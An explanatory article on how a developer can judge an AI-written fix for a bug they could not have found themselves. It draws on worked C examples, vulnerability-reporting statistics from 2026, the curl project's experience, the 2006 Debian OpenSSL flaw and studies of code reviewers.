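# Trusting an AI-generated fix for a bug the developer could not have found

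## What has to be true before a bug fix can be trusted?

AI systems now find software bugs that developers missed, and they often propose fixes too. A bug is a mistake in a program's source code that makes the program behave wrongly. A fix, or patch, is a change to the code meant to remove the bug. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make the software do something it should not, such as reveal private data. Researchers study AI-written fixes for both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, and results for one may not apply to the other.

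Judging a fix is hardest in specialised code, such as cryptography, compilers and operating-system kernels, where correctness depends on knowledge that most programmers lack. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had opened only to selected partners, found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also built a working attack that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An attacker could have put up a fake bank site that looked legitimate to every visitor. The flaw now has a patch.

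Suppose a developer who looks after cryptographic code, but isn't a cryptographer, receives an AI-generated report of a flaw they lacked the mathematics to find. The report explains the flaw and includes a fix. Reports like this are becoming normal. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a candidate patch whenever its tools produce one, labels where the patch came from, and offers to work on a "production-quality fix" with the maintainer, the person responsible for the project who decides which changes to merge. In one report to Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, Anthropic included a patch written by Claude and validated by Anthropic staff. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises anyone who reports an AI-found vulnerability to include a patch and test cases.

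### Four claims inside one decision

A developer who merges such a fix accepts four separate claims:

- The bug is real. At least one input makes the program misbehave.
- The diagnosis names the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the failure possible. This may lie far from the place where the failure shows.
- The fix removes the bug on every path through the program and for every input.
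- The fix breaks nothing else. Whatever worked correctly before still works.

These claims differ in logical form, and so they need different evidence. Three lines of the programming language C are enough to show it:

```c
unsigned char buf[16];
if (len > 16) return ERROR;
memcpy(buf + off, src, len);
```

The first line reserves a buffer of 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15. The last line copies `len` bytes into the buffer, starting `off` bytes from its beginning. Both numbers come from outside the program, and each is a 32-bit unsigned integer, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The middle line is a bounds check meant to stop the copy from running past the end of the buffer, but it tests only the length, not the starting point. With `off` = 8 and `len` = 12, the check allows the copy because 12 is less than 16, but the copy fills bytes 8 to 19, so the last four bytes overwrite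 memory that belongs to something else.

That pair of numbers is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the bug. The bug is real if any input triggers it, so one working example is enough to prove it, and a developer can run the example without understanding why it works. Failing to find an example doesn't prove the bug is absent, since the bad input may be one that nobody tried.

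Now suppose that the AI proposes to replace the middle line with this:

```c
if (off + len > 16) return ERROR;
```

The new check looks right and rejects the PoC, because 8 + 12 is 20, but it fails when the sum is too large for a 32-bit integer. Any sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps round and starts again from zero. With `off` = 4,294,967,295 and `len` = 2, the computer stores the sum as 1, so the check allows the copy and the program tries to write to memory about four gigabytes past the buffer. Programmers call a fix like this overfitted because it passes the tests at hand without removing the root cause. Here, the root cause is that the check does not guarantee that the copy ends inside the buffer.

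A fix removes the bug completely only if it works for every one of the roughly 18 quintillion possible pairs of `off` and `len`. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. Only about one pair in 253 million defeats the new check, so a test of a million random pairs would have about a 99.6 per cent chance of missing the fault. Testers seldom choose values at random, and one who knows that integers wrap would try an extreme value first and expose the fault at once. But whoever wrote the faulty check probably didn't know that integers wrap, and so might not think to try one.

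A correct version avoids the addition:

```c
if (off > 16 || len > 16 - off) return ERROR;
```

A copy that passes the first half of the check has an `off` of at most 16, so `16 − off` cannot go below zero. A copy that also passes the second half has a `len` of at most `16 − off`, so it ends inside the buffer. This reasoning covers every pair of `off` and `len`, which no practical amount of testing could do.

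The claim that nothing else breaks is universal too, and a change that removes the bug can still violate it. Writing `>=` in place of the second `>` in the correct version still stops every overflow, but it also rejects any copy that exactly reaches the end of the buffer, such as a full 16 bytes starting at byte 0. An unconditional `return ERROR;` would remove the bug for every input and make the function useless. Developers usually guard against such breakage by running the project's regression suite, the tests it had before the fix, to check that old behaviour survives. The suite would catch the `>=` mistake only if it included a test that fills the buffer to the last byte.

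Even then, the developer has to know that a full buffer is allowed. A specification is a precise statement of what code must do, and an oracle is whatever determines, for a given input, whether the program's output is right. A crash can serve as the oracle for a memory error. But nothing crashes when a cryptography library accepts a forged certificate, and the forgery looks like a successful login to anyone who does not know that the library should have rejected it.

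A diagnosis is a claim about cause, and several causes can fit the same PoC. "Copies of more than eight bytes are too long" fits the example above, and so does "the check ignores the starting point". A developer can tell them apart by working out what each implies for other inputs. If length alone were the cause, copying 12 bytes to the start of the buffer would overflow it, but it doesn't. Copying two bytes to position 15 does. A wrong diagnosis tends to produce a fix that both misses some overflows and rejects safe inputs. Here, a limit of eight bytes would block the PoC but let the two-byte overflow through and reject harmless 12-byte copies.

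Professional teams can block one example of a bug and mistakenly believe they have removed the bug. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2022 before developers had fixed them. At least half were closely related to known bugs. In two cases, one in the Windows component win32k and one in the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the proof of concept's route through the code but left the root cause in place, and attackers then reached the same vulnerability by another route. In a third case, a Windows flaw nicknamed PetitPotam, the earlier patch had regressed, which shows that later changes can undo even a sound fix. These fixes predate the present wave of AI-written patches. Stone looked only at bugs that attackers exploited, so we cannot infer from her cases how often fixes fail in general.

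### Is checking easier than finding?

The usual reason for optimism is that people can often check an answer they could never have found. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 work. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate, meaning that it lets a person confirm an answer without knowing how it was found.

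A working proof-of-concept exploit proves that a bug is real. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used cryptography library, said of Anthropic's reports that when one comes with a real exploit, an engineer "can verify it right away". He was talking about reports, though, and the exploit can't prove that a fix is correct. If the developer runs it again after the fix and it fails, that shows only that this one input no longer works.

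A universal claim can have a certificate, such as the two-step argument for the correct bounds check, which a developer can follow with school algebra. A formal proof is a larger-scale version, explicit enough for a computer to check each step. It needs a specification, and somebody has to know enough to judge whether that specification is right.

How much easier it is to check a fix than to find the bug depends on why the developer missed the bug. Some bugs survive because nobody looked hard enough. Anthropic (2026) lists one in NSS, a library of security code, where an array had room for 22 protocol extensions but the program could supply 23. A developer can confirm by counting that a limit of 23 stops that overflow, though the root cause may be the habit of maintaining the number by hand. Other bugs survive because spotting them takes specialist knowledge. The same list includes a flaw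 in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge any signature in a scheme called ECCSI by setting two of its numbers to zero. A patch that rejects those zeros stops the reported forgery. To judge whether that is enough, a developer has to know whether any other values behave like zero in the same arithmetic, which takes much the same knowledge of elliptic curves as finding the bug did.

An expert can avoid the problem by not relying on the AI's fix. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, Valsorda describes writing a new implementation of ML-DSA, a signature algorithm, that rejected every valid signature. He gave the failing tests to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Within minutes it found that his verification routine extracted the high bits of a value twice, and it wrote a fix that passed the tests. Valsorda thought the fix was mediocre, so he discarded it and redesigned the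 function to take the high bits as input, with a different data type for them. He then gave the tool two older bugs of his own, and it found both, although one of its fixes corrected the length of a block of memory but not its capacity. Three bugs from one programmer are thin evidence about the tool. Valsorda saw no need to trust the model or review its output, because he used it only to find where the bug was and could reason about the bug himself. A developer who cannot do that reasoning cannot work this way.

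In their guide, Aniszczyk and colleagues expect AI models to give developers expertise that their teams lack. But they also write that using these tools well takes more expertise, not less, and that people who do not understand the problem will get worse results. They draw on the experience of maintainers and security engineers and offer no measurements.

### Reports and repairs in 2026

The question has become pressing because maintainers have received far more reports since spring 2026, many of them about real flaws. In earlier years, they complained mostly about worthless AI-generated reports. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

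The best-documented figures are for Claude Mythos Preview. In about nine weeks that spring, Anthropic reported 1,596 suspected vulnerabilities to open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, only 467 had outside review before they reached maintainers. The other 1,129 were sent without it, at the maintainers' request. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, which covers an analysis by the security firm Tuskira, calls all 1,596 verified, but this breakdown does not support that. By 22 May, 97 of the 1,596 (about 6 per cent) had a visible fix in the project's own code. Tuskira treats this as a lower bound because some maintainers release fixes quietly.

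Anthropic published a newer count on 2 November 2026.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | about 6% | about 12% |

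The two columns are not quite comparable. The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had just removed many duplicates from its totals, so the doubled share alone does not show that maintainers are catching up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favourable count. The security company examined only the entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000.

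In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most projects were still early in the customary 90 days before disclosure, some patches had gone uncounted, and maintainers had more work than they could handle. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The company's new service sends its findings without human review to projects that sign up, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

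For a maintainer in this position, a ready-made fix is very attractive. Companies already use such fixes on their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. None of these totals measures whether the fixes were right. Anthropic's dashboard glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch having landed after the report went out, so an overfitted patch would count the same as a correct one.

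## How can a developer confirm that the reported bug is real?

A developer can often confirm a bug without understanding it, as long as the report includes a proof of concept and the bug makes the program fail visibly. When the program doesn't fail visibly, the developer also has to know what it should have done.

### Running the proof of concept

Suppose the three faulty lines from the buffer example are in a function called `store`, and the report comes with a small program, called a harness, that calls `store` with `off` = 8 and `len` = 12. The developer first builds the unpatched version of the code in which the AI found the bug. The harness is untrusted code, so the developer should run it on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

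An ordinary build may show nothing wrong, because the four stray bytes can land on memory that the program never uses again. The developer therefore switches on a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops a program and reports when it misuses memory or does something undefined. A shortened report from AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, would look like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
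WRITE of size 12
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in store    packet.c:41
    #2 in main     harness.c:5
'buf' (line 39) <== Memory access overflows this variable
```

The top two lines mean that a 12-byte copy ran past the end of a buffer, and the bottom line identifies the buffer. The numbered lines trace the function calls, most recent first. Line 0 is in the sanitizer, which replaces standard functions such as `memcpy` with versions that check each access. The developer reads down to the first line that belongs to the project, here line 41 of `packet.c`. It is easy to stop at the sanitizer's line by mistake. For example, Anthropic published a vulnerability in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, with the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827", which is a line in the sanitizer's code.

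The developer then runs the harness again with harmless values, such as `off` = 0 and `len` = 12. If that fails too, something is probably wrong with the harness or the build. If the original values cause no failure, the bug may still be real, since some bugs appear only on certain operating systems or with certain build options.

A genuine sanitizer report can also come from a harness that misuses the code. If the documentation for `store` requires callers to keep `off + len` within 16, the fault is in the harness, which broke that rule. The developers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, had to rule out similar findings in May 2026, when a scan with Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, described the outcome in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. After some hours of work,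 the security team accepted one vulnerability, as low-severity. Three findings concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team classed the last as an ordinary bug.

Finally, the developer traces where the bad input comes from. If `off` arrives in a network packet, an attacker can choose its value. If the only function that calls `store` always passes 0, nobody can trigger the overflow in the current program, although a later change could expose it. The most convincing PoC therefore triggers the overflow in the whole program, using input that outsiders can supply, such as a file or a web request. A developer who receives only a harness for an internal function can ask the reporter for a PoC of this kind.

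### What a crash leaves open

A crash doesn't show where the root cause is. In the example, the sanitizer points to the copy on line 41, but the mistake is in the check on line 40. In larger programs, the two can be much farther apart. In one of Anthropic's published findings, an OpenSSL function freed an object that belonged to the calling program. The failure appears only when that program next uses the object, perhaps in code that someone else wrote.

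Whether an attacker can reach a bug can depend on the installation as well as the code. One company's network rules might block the only route to a flaw that is exposed on another company's servers. The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing Mythos Preview. According to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, only a fraction of the findings were true exposures once its experts had considered reachability and existing defences. Tenable sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

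A bug's severity depends on whether an attacker can reach the flawed code and what they would gain. Many organisations calculate severity with a formula called CVSS. The curl team gave up on CVSS and, as Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se, rates each flaw using its own knowledge of the code and how people use it. A developer who lacks that knowledge can run a proof of concept successfully and still not know whether the fix is urgent.

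### How often are AI reports right?

A PoC matters partly because AI models that only read code raise many false alarms. In *The state of AI for security*, the cloud company AWS tested 12 models on vulnerable code and on safe code that looks vulnerable. The models classified each sample in a single pass, without tools. Under a direct prompt, they wrongly flagged 41 to 99 per cent of the safe samples. A prompt that demanded proof of an exploit cut the false-alarm rate by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed 7 to 44 per cent of the real vulnerabilities. AWS discarded samples that models easily judged correctly, so the error rates on everyday code are probably lower.

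Anthropic's findings fare much better because outside security firms try to reproduce them. By 22 May 2026, firms had checked 1,900 of Mythos Preview's candidates and confirmed 1,726 (90.8 per cent), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. By November they had checked 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2 per cent. The firms started with the candidates that looked most serious, so the rest may be less reliable.

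A confirmed finding may still be of little use to a maintainer. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix the bug because it affects code that attackers cannot normally reach, or if somebody had already reported it. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

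The model was less accurate about severity than about whether a bug was real. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real bugs. Tuskira's analysis, covered by Help Net Security, also found that the model rated bugs as more serious than maintainers did.

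Anthropic's November figures look better, but they probably leave out many overrated bugs. Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. These were all findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to the serious ones. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings and lowered most of the others by one level, to "high". Anthropic says this is because the firms know each project's severity rules and Claude does not.

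### What changed at curl

The curl project's experience shows how these percentages affect the people who receive the reports. In one week of January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* wrote that dealing with them "took a good while" and that some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. On 31 January he ended the rewards that curl had paid for vulnerabilities since 2019. He called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

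By April he was no longer receiving worthless AI reports. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) quotes him saying that curl was getting "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all written with AI help. In May, he wrote that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. By then, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but much better AI models appeared in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

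Other projects may not have seen the same improvement. Help Net Security also describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low quality or AI-generated. But the question covered all proposed changes and grouped low-quality and AI-generated work together.

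In November, curl received a batch of 45 unreviewed vulnerability reports from Anthropic's opt-in scanning service. Each came with a reproducer, the curl team's word for a PoC. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the service's 45 findings, 91 per cent identified something in the code that needed fixing, and about 11 per cent identified something an attacker could use. Anthropic had rated all but one of the findings as low severity, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so a stricter standard accounts for part of the gap. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Some of the suggested patches were almost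 exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix.

### Checking reports before maintainers see them

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft tried to move this work away from maintainers. They turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

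According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft AI model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks averaged about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs and had included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

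Some of the thousands of findings were duplicates, so the drop to 99 reports doesn't mean that nearly all the findings were false. The six projects already received support from a GitHub security fund, and the maintainers got a worked-out solution as well as a confirmed bug, so it isn't safe to conclude that checked reports get fixed faster than others. It is easier to see that checking saves maintainers effort. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour, before any work on a fix.

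### Bugs that never crash

Fuzzing runs a program on many machine-generated inputs to provoke failures. It misses bugs that cause no visible failure, and AI systems now report those in large numbers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built a system called NOVA that read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, only 8 per cent were of kinds that fuzzing handles well. The other 92 per cent included missing permission checks, where a program confirms who a user is but not whether that user may do what they ask.

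Suppose a web application shows an invoice to any logged-in user who enters its number. A PoC logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and receives it. This is a serious vulnerability if invoices are private, but intended behavior if the application is an internal accounting tool whose users all share the same records. The PoC produces the same result in both cases, so the developer needs a specification to tell them apart, such as a sentence in the documentation or a decision by whoever is responsible for the application. A useful bug report states what the program did, what it should have done, and how the reporter knows what it should have done.

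An AI model may have inferred the intended behaviour from the code. Stenberg says one strength of AI tools is that they detect when code does not do what the comment beside it describes. Such a mismatch proves that one of the two is wrong, but it might be the comment. The completely wrong finding at curl treated correct behaviour as the flaw, and the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. The curl developers noticed the error because they knew what the code was for. A developer without that knowledge should look for a written rule before accepting such a finding.

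NOVA put every finding through an automated validation process. In 2,776 cases where an application relied on a flawed package, it also ran a working proof of concept from the application itself, which is good evidence that the flaw is reachable there. But Palo Alto Networks had not named any of the affected projects or published any CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for vulnerabilities, so outsiders couldn't ask the projects' developers whether the behaviour was wrong. The company found that 85 of the findings matched publicly recorded vulnerabilities, which supports those findings, but they make up only 0.6 per cent of the total.

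Reported bugs are easier to confirm in cryptographic code, because a public standard often defines the right behaviour. The encryption method ChaCha20-Poly1305, for example, attaches a short tag to each message so that the recipient can detect tampering. One of the bugs that Anthropic reported in wolfSSL was a decryption function that never checked this tag. A developer can test for this bug without understanding the mathematics, by altering one bit of an encrypted message and passing it to the function. The standard requires the recipient to reject the altered message, so if the function accepts it, the bug is real.

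Other cryptographic bugs are harder to see, even when the developer has a standard to check against. Anthropic also found that wolfSSL reused a nonce in one of its encryption modes. A nonce is a number that must never be used twice with the same key. Every message still decrypts correctly, so the developer has to know this rule and compare the nonces of different messages to confirm the bug.

### Confirming a diagnosis with test vectors

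When Valsorda debugged his ML-DSA code with Claude Code in 2025, he had test vectors, which are known inputs paired with the correct outputs. His signing function produced exactly the signatures in the vectors, so he knew they were valid, but his verification function rejected them. This proved that the bug was real before he used the AI tool.

The vectors also helped confirm the tool's diagnosis. To sign a message, ML-DSA calculates a set of large numbers, keeps only the high bits of each and feeds them into a hash, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. The verifier reconstructs the same high bits, hashes them and compares the fingerprints. Valsorda had written one function that extracted the high bits and prepared them for hashing. The signing code correctly passed it the full numbers, but the verification code passed it numbers that an earlier step had already reduced to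 their high bits. The function reduced them again, so the fingerprints never matched.

Valsorda told Claude Code in his prompt that these values differed between signing and verification. Claude Code identified the cause from the code, then wrote a small test that repeated half of the verification process to check its explanation. After it changed the code, the test vectors passed. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because a change that left the values wrong would almost never produce a matching fingerprint. A function that accepted every signature would also pass, but testing it with a deliberately corrupted signature would reveal the problem.

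The two older bugs were in the signing code at the same time, which made the evidence harder to interpret. At first the program appeared to loop forever. Claude Code found and corrected some wrong constants, then stopped, even though the tests still failed. The program now finished, but it produced a wrong signature. A developer who looked only at the test result might have missed this change and rejected a correct diagnosis. Valsorda started a new session, and the tool found that one value was 32 bits long when it should have been 32 bytes. He had found this bug himself earlier, helped by noticing that only the first four bytes (32 bits) of the signature were correct.

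Test vectors could confirm what was wrong, but not whether a fix was well designed. Valsorda wrote that he would usually want to rewrite the tool's fixes himself.

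## Can a developer judge the fix by reading it?

After confirming the bug, most developers would read the fix. They have good reason to expect this to be enough, because many fixes are only a few lines long, the AI explains what it changed and why, and they now know which part of the code to look at.

Reading a fix may not be enough to judge it, because even a short fix can depend on a lot of other code. To know that it removes the bug on every path and breaks nothing else, the developer has to know how the rest of the program uses what the fix changed. A developer who didn't know enough to find the bug may not know this either.

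Experiments with human reviewers give more support to the pessimistic view. Reviewers catch many mistakes but accept many wrong fixes, even when they know roughly where the bug is.

### How much code does a short fix depend on?

A developer can judge some fixes from the changed lines alone, such as the correct bounds check in the buffer example. Whether the copy stays inside the buffer depends only on `off`, `len` and the buffer's size, and all three appear within a few lines of each other.

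Other fixes are just as short but depend on code elsewhere. Suppose an AI reports that a program never releases the memory that holds a damaged packet, so that it slowly runs out of memory. The proposed fix adds one line:

```c
if (damaged(packet)) {
    free(packet);      /* added */
    return ERROR;
}
```

The function `free` releases memory for the program to reuse. The new line is right if no other code uses the packet afterwards. But if the calling function also frees the packet whenever it receives `ERROR`, the program now frees the same memory twice, which attackers can sometimes exploit. If another part of the program keeps a list of recent packets, the list now points to memory that may soon hold something else. The code above looks the same in every case, so to judge the fix, the developer has to find all the code that can keep a pointer to a packet and work out which part is responsible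 for freeing it. The OpenSSL function described earlier, which freed its caller's object, contained this kind of mistake.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password manager company 1Password, think such fixes are hardly worth reviewing. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they had AI models patch six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose bugs whose official fixes changed several files, functions or paths through the code. They argue that judging such a patch confidently often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one, a conclusion Wheeler quotes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Because they also found most of the AI patches faulty, the researchers expect reviewers to spend most of their time rejecting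 code.

This claim is a judgement, because the experiment tested the models' patches and not the people who might review them. It is plausible for complex bugs. In the packet example, a developer who has worked out which code should free the packet has already done most of the work of writing the fix. But the same developer could reject a bad fix with much less effort, since finding one input that still triggers the bug is enough.

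The claim doesn't extend to simple bugs either. Wheeler points out that many vulnerabilities need a change to only one line or a few adjacent ones. A developer can check many of those changes quickly. Checking the NSS array limit, for example, took only counting.

Mierczuk and colleagues could also compare each AI patch with the fix the project's developers had already released, which a developer with a newly discovered bug cannot do.

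### Two identical lines in Debian's OpenSSL

The length of a fix was a poor guide to its difficulty long before AI models wrote any. In 2006, a volunteer maintained the OpenSSL package for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program uses memory before storing anything in it, was producing a stream of warnings about programs that used OpenSSL. The maintainer traced them to two places in OpenSSL's random number generator, which had the same line of code:

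```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

The line mixes the contents of a buffer, `buf`, into the calculation that produces random numbers. It appeared in two functions. One delivers the random numbers, and there `buf` was the space where they would be written. Its earlier contents were of little use, so removing the line from that function would have been harmless. The other function collects unpredictable data to seed the generator, and there `buf` held that data. Removing the line from it left the seed data out of the calculation.

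In May 2006 the maintainer wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list and proposed disabling both lines. He admitted that he did not know what this would do to the random number generator, and asked for opinions. He described the lines as adding uninitialised data, which was a fair description of only one of them. An OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour of removing them if it helped with debugging.

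Debian's first affected package appeared in September 2006. From then on, the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number Linux gives each running program. By default there were only 32,767 possible IDs, so the generator could produce at most 32,767 different keys of a given type and length on a given kind of processor. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one. Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008. Installing the corrected version did not make existing keys safe, so users also had to replace every key they had made with the faulty version.

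The change stopped the warnings, as the maintainer wanted, and programs kept working. Each key looked random on its own, so only someone who compared keys from many machines would have seen the repeats. A reviewer could tell which of the two deletions was harmless and which was disastrous only by tracing what `buf` contained in each function. The maintainer sensibly asked an expert, but included a mistaken description with the question. A developer who forwards an AI's explanation to a specialist risks passing on a mistake in the same way.

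### How often do reviewers miss flaws?

The Debian case shows that reading can fail, but not how often. Several experiments have measured how well people find vulnerabilities in code review. The participants reviewed new features rather than fixes, so the results apply only indirectly, but the task is much the same because a faulty fix is also new code with a mistake in it.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers planted one of two vulnerabilities in each copy. One was SQL injection, a common textbook example. The program inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command of their own. In the other, the program accepted a number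 without checking its limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Both vulnerabilities arise because the program doesn't properly check its input.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
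| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped reviewers far more when the flaw was familiar. Two-thirds of those whose code contained the unchecked number never found it, although they knew there was a vulnerability somewhere in roughly 140 lines and needed no specialist knowledge to understand it. This is evidence against the idea that a developer who knows where to look will see what is wrong.

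The researchers had also added an ordinary bug to the code. In eight of the answers about why they had missed the unchecked number, participants said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Similarly, a developer who corrects an obvious fault in an AI's fix may stop there and assume the rest is sound.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) later tested whether better instructions would help. In the experiment, 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users for a website. The code had two flaws. It stored passwords using MD5, which cryptographers have long considered broken, and it wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text when the database reported an error. Some participants received ordinary review instructions, and others were told to look for security problems. Two further groups also received a checklist, one with 22 questions and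 the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 relevant questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

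Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who were asked to think about security had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability. The share who found the MD5 vulnerability increased less, roughly tripling. That is still a large gain from one sentence of instructions, and checklists did not add significantly to it.

Reviewers seem to need the reminder because they seldom think of security unprompted. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they look for in a code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

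A developer who receives a fix for a vulnerability has already been reminded to think about security, so the figures for prompted reviewers are more relevant. Even when given seven relevant questions, nearly a third of reviewers missed MD5 and more than half missed the logged password. Among people who had been asked to look for security problems and still missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. In the group with ordinary instructions, one participant who was "not very familiar with cryptography" had assumed that somebody else would assess the security separately.

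Experience may not solve the problem. In an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their higher counts may partly reflect a greater willingness to report problems.

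All these participants read unfamiliar code for an experiment. Maintainers know their own projects and have more at stake, so they may do better. But a maintainer of specialised code that somebody else wrote may know it little better than the participants knew theirs.

### How a wrong fix misleads developers

Reading an AI's proposed fix can influence the developer's own thinking, a difficulty that these experiments did not include. Researchers have studied this effect since before modern AI models existed, using automated repair tools. These tools try many small changes to a program until one passes all the tests, so they often produce overfitted fixes.

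In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to repair five real bugs in Java programs. The participants were graduate students, software engineers and workers from an online job market. For each bug, they saw either the name of the faulty function or one of two machine-made patches. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had rated one more acceptable than the other.

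People who knew only the location of the bug fixed it correctly in 52 of 109 attempts (48 per cent). Those who were also given the better patch succeeded in 82 of 116 (71 per cent), and those given the worse one in only 37 of 112 (33 per cent), so a poor patch was worse than none. Participants said they doubted whether machine-made patches dealt with root causes, but this general doubt evidently did not protect them from particular bad patches.

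The first group's result also suggests that knowing where to look may not be enough for the developer to judge the fix. People in that group knew which function was faulty and had tests that demonstrated the bug, but they still failed to fix it about half the time.

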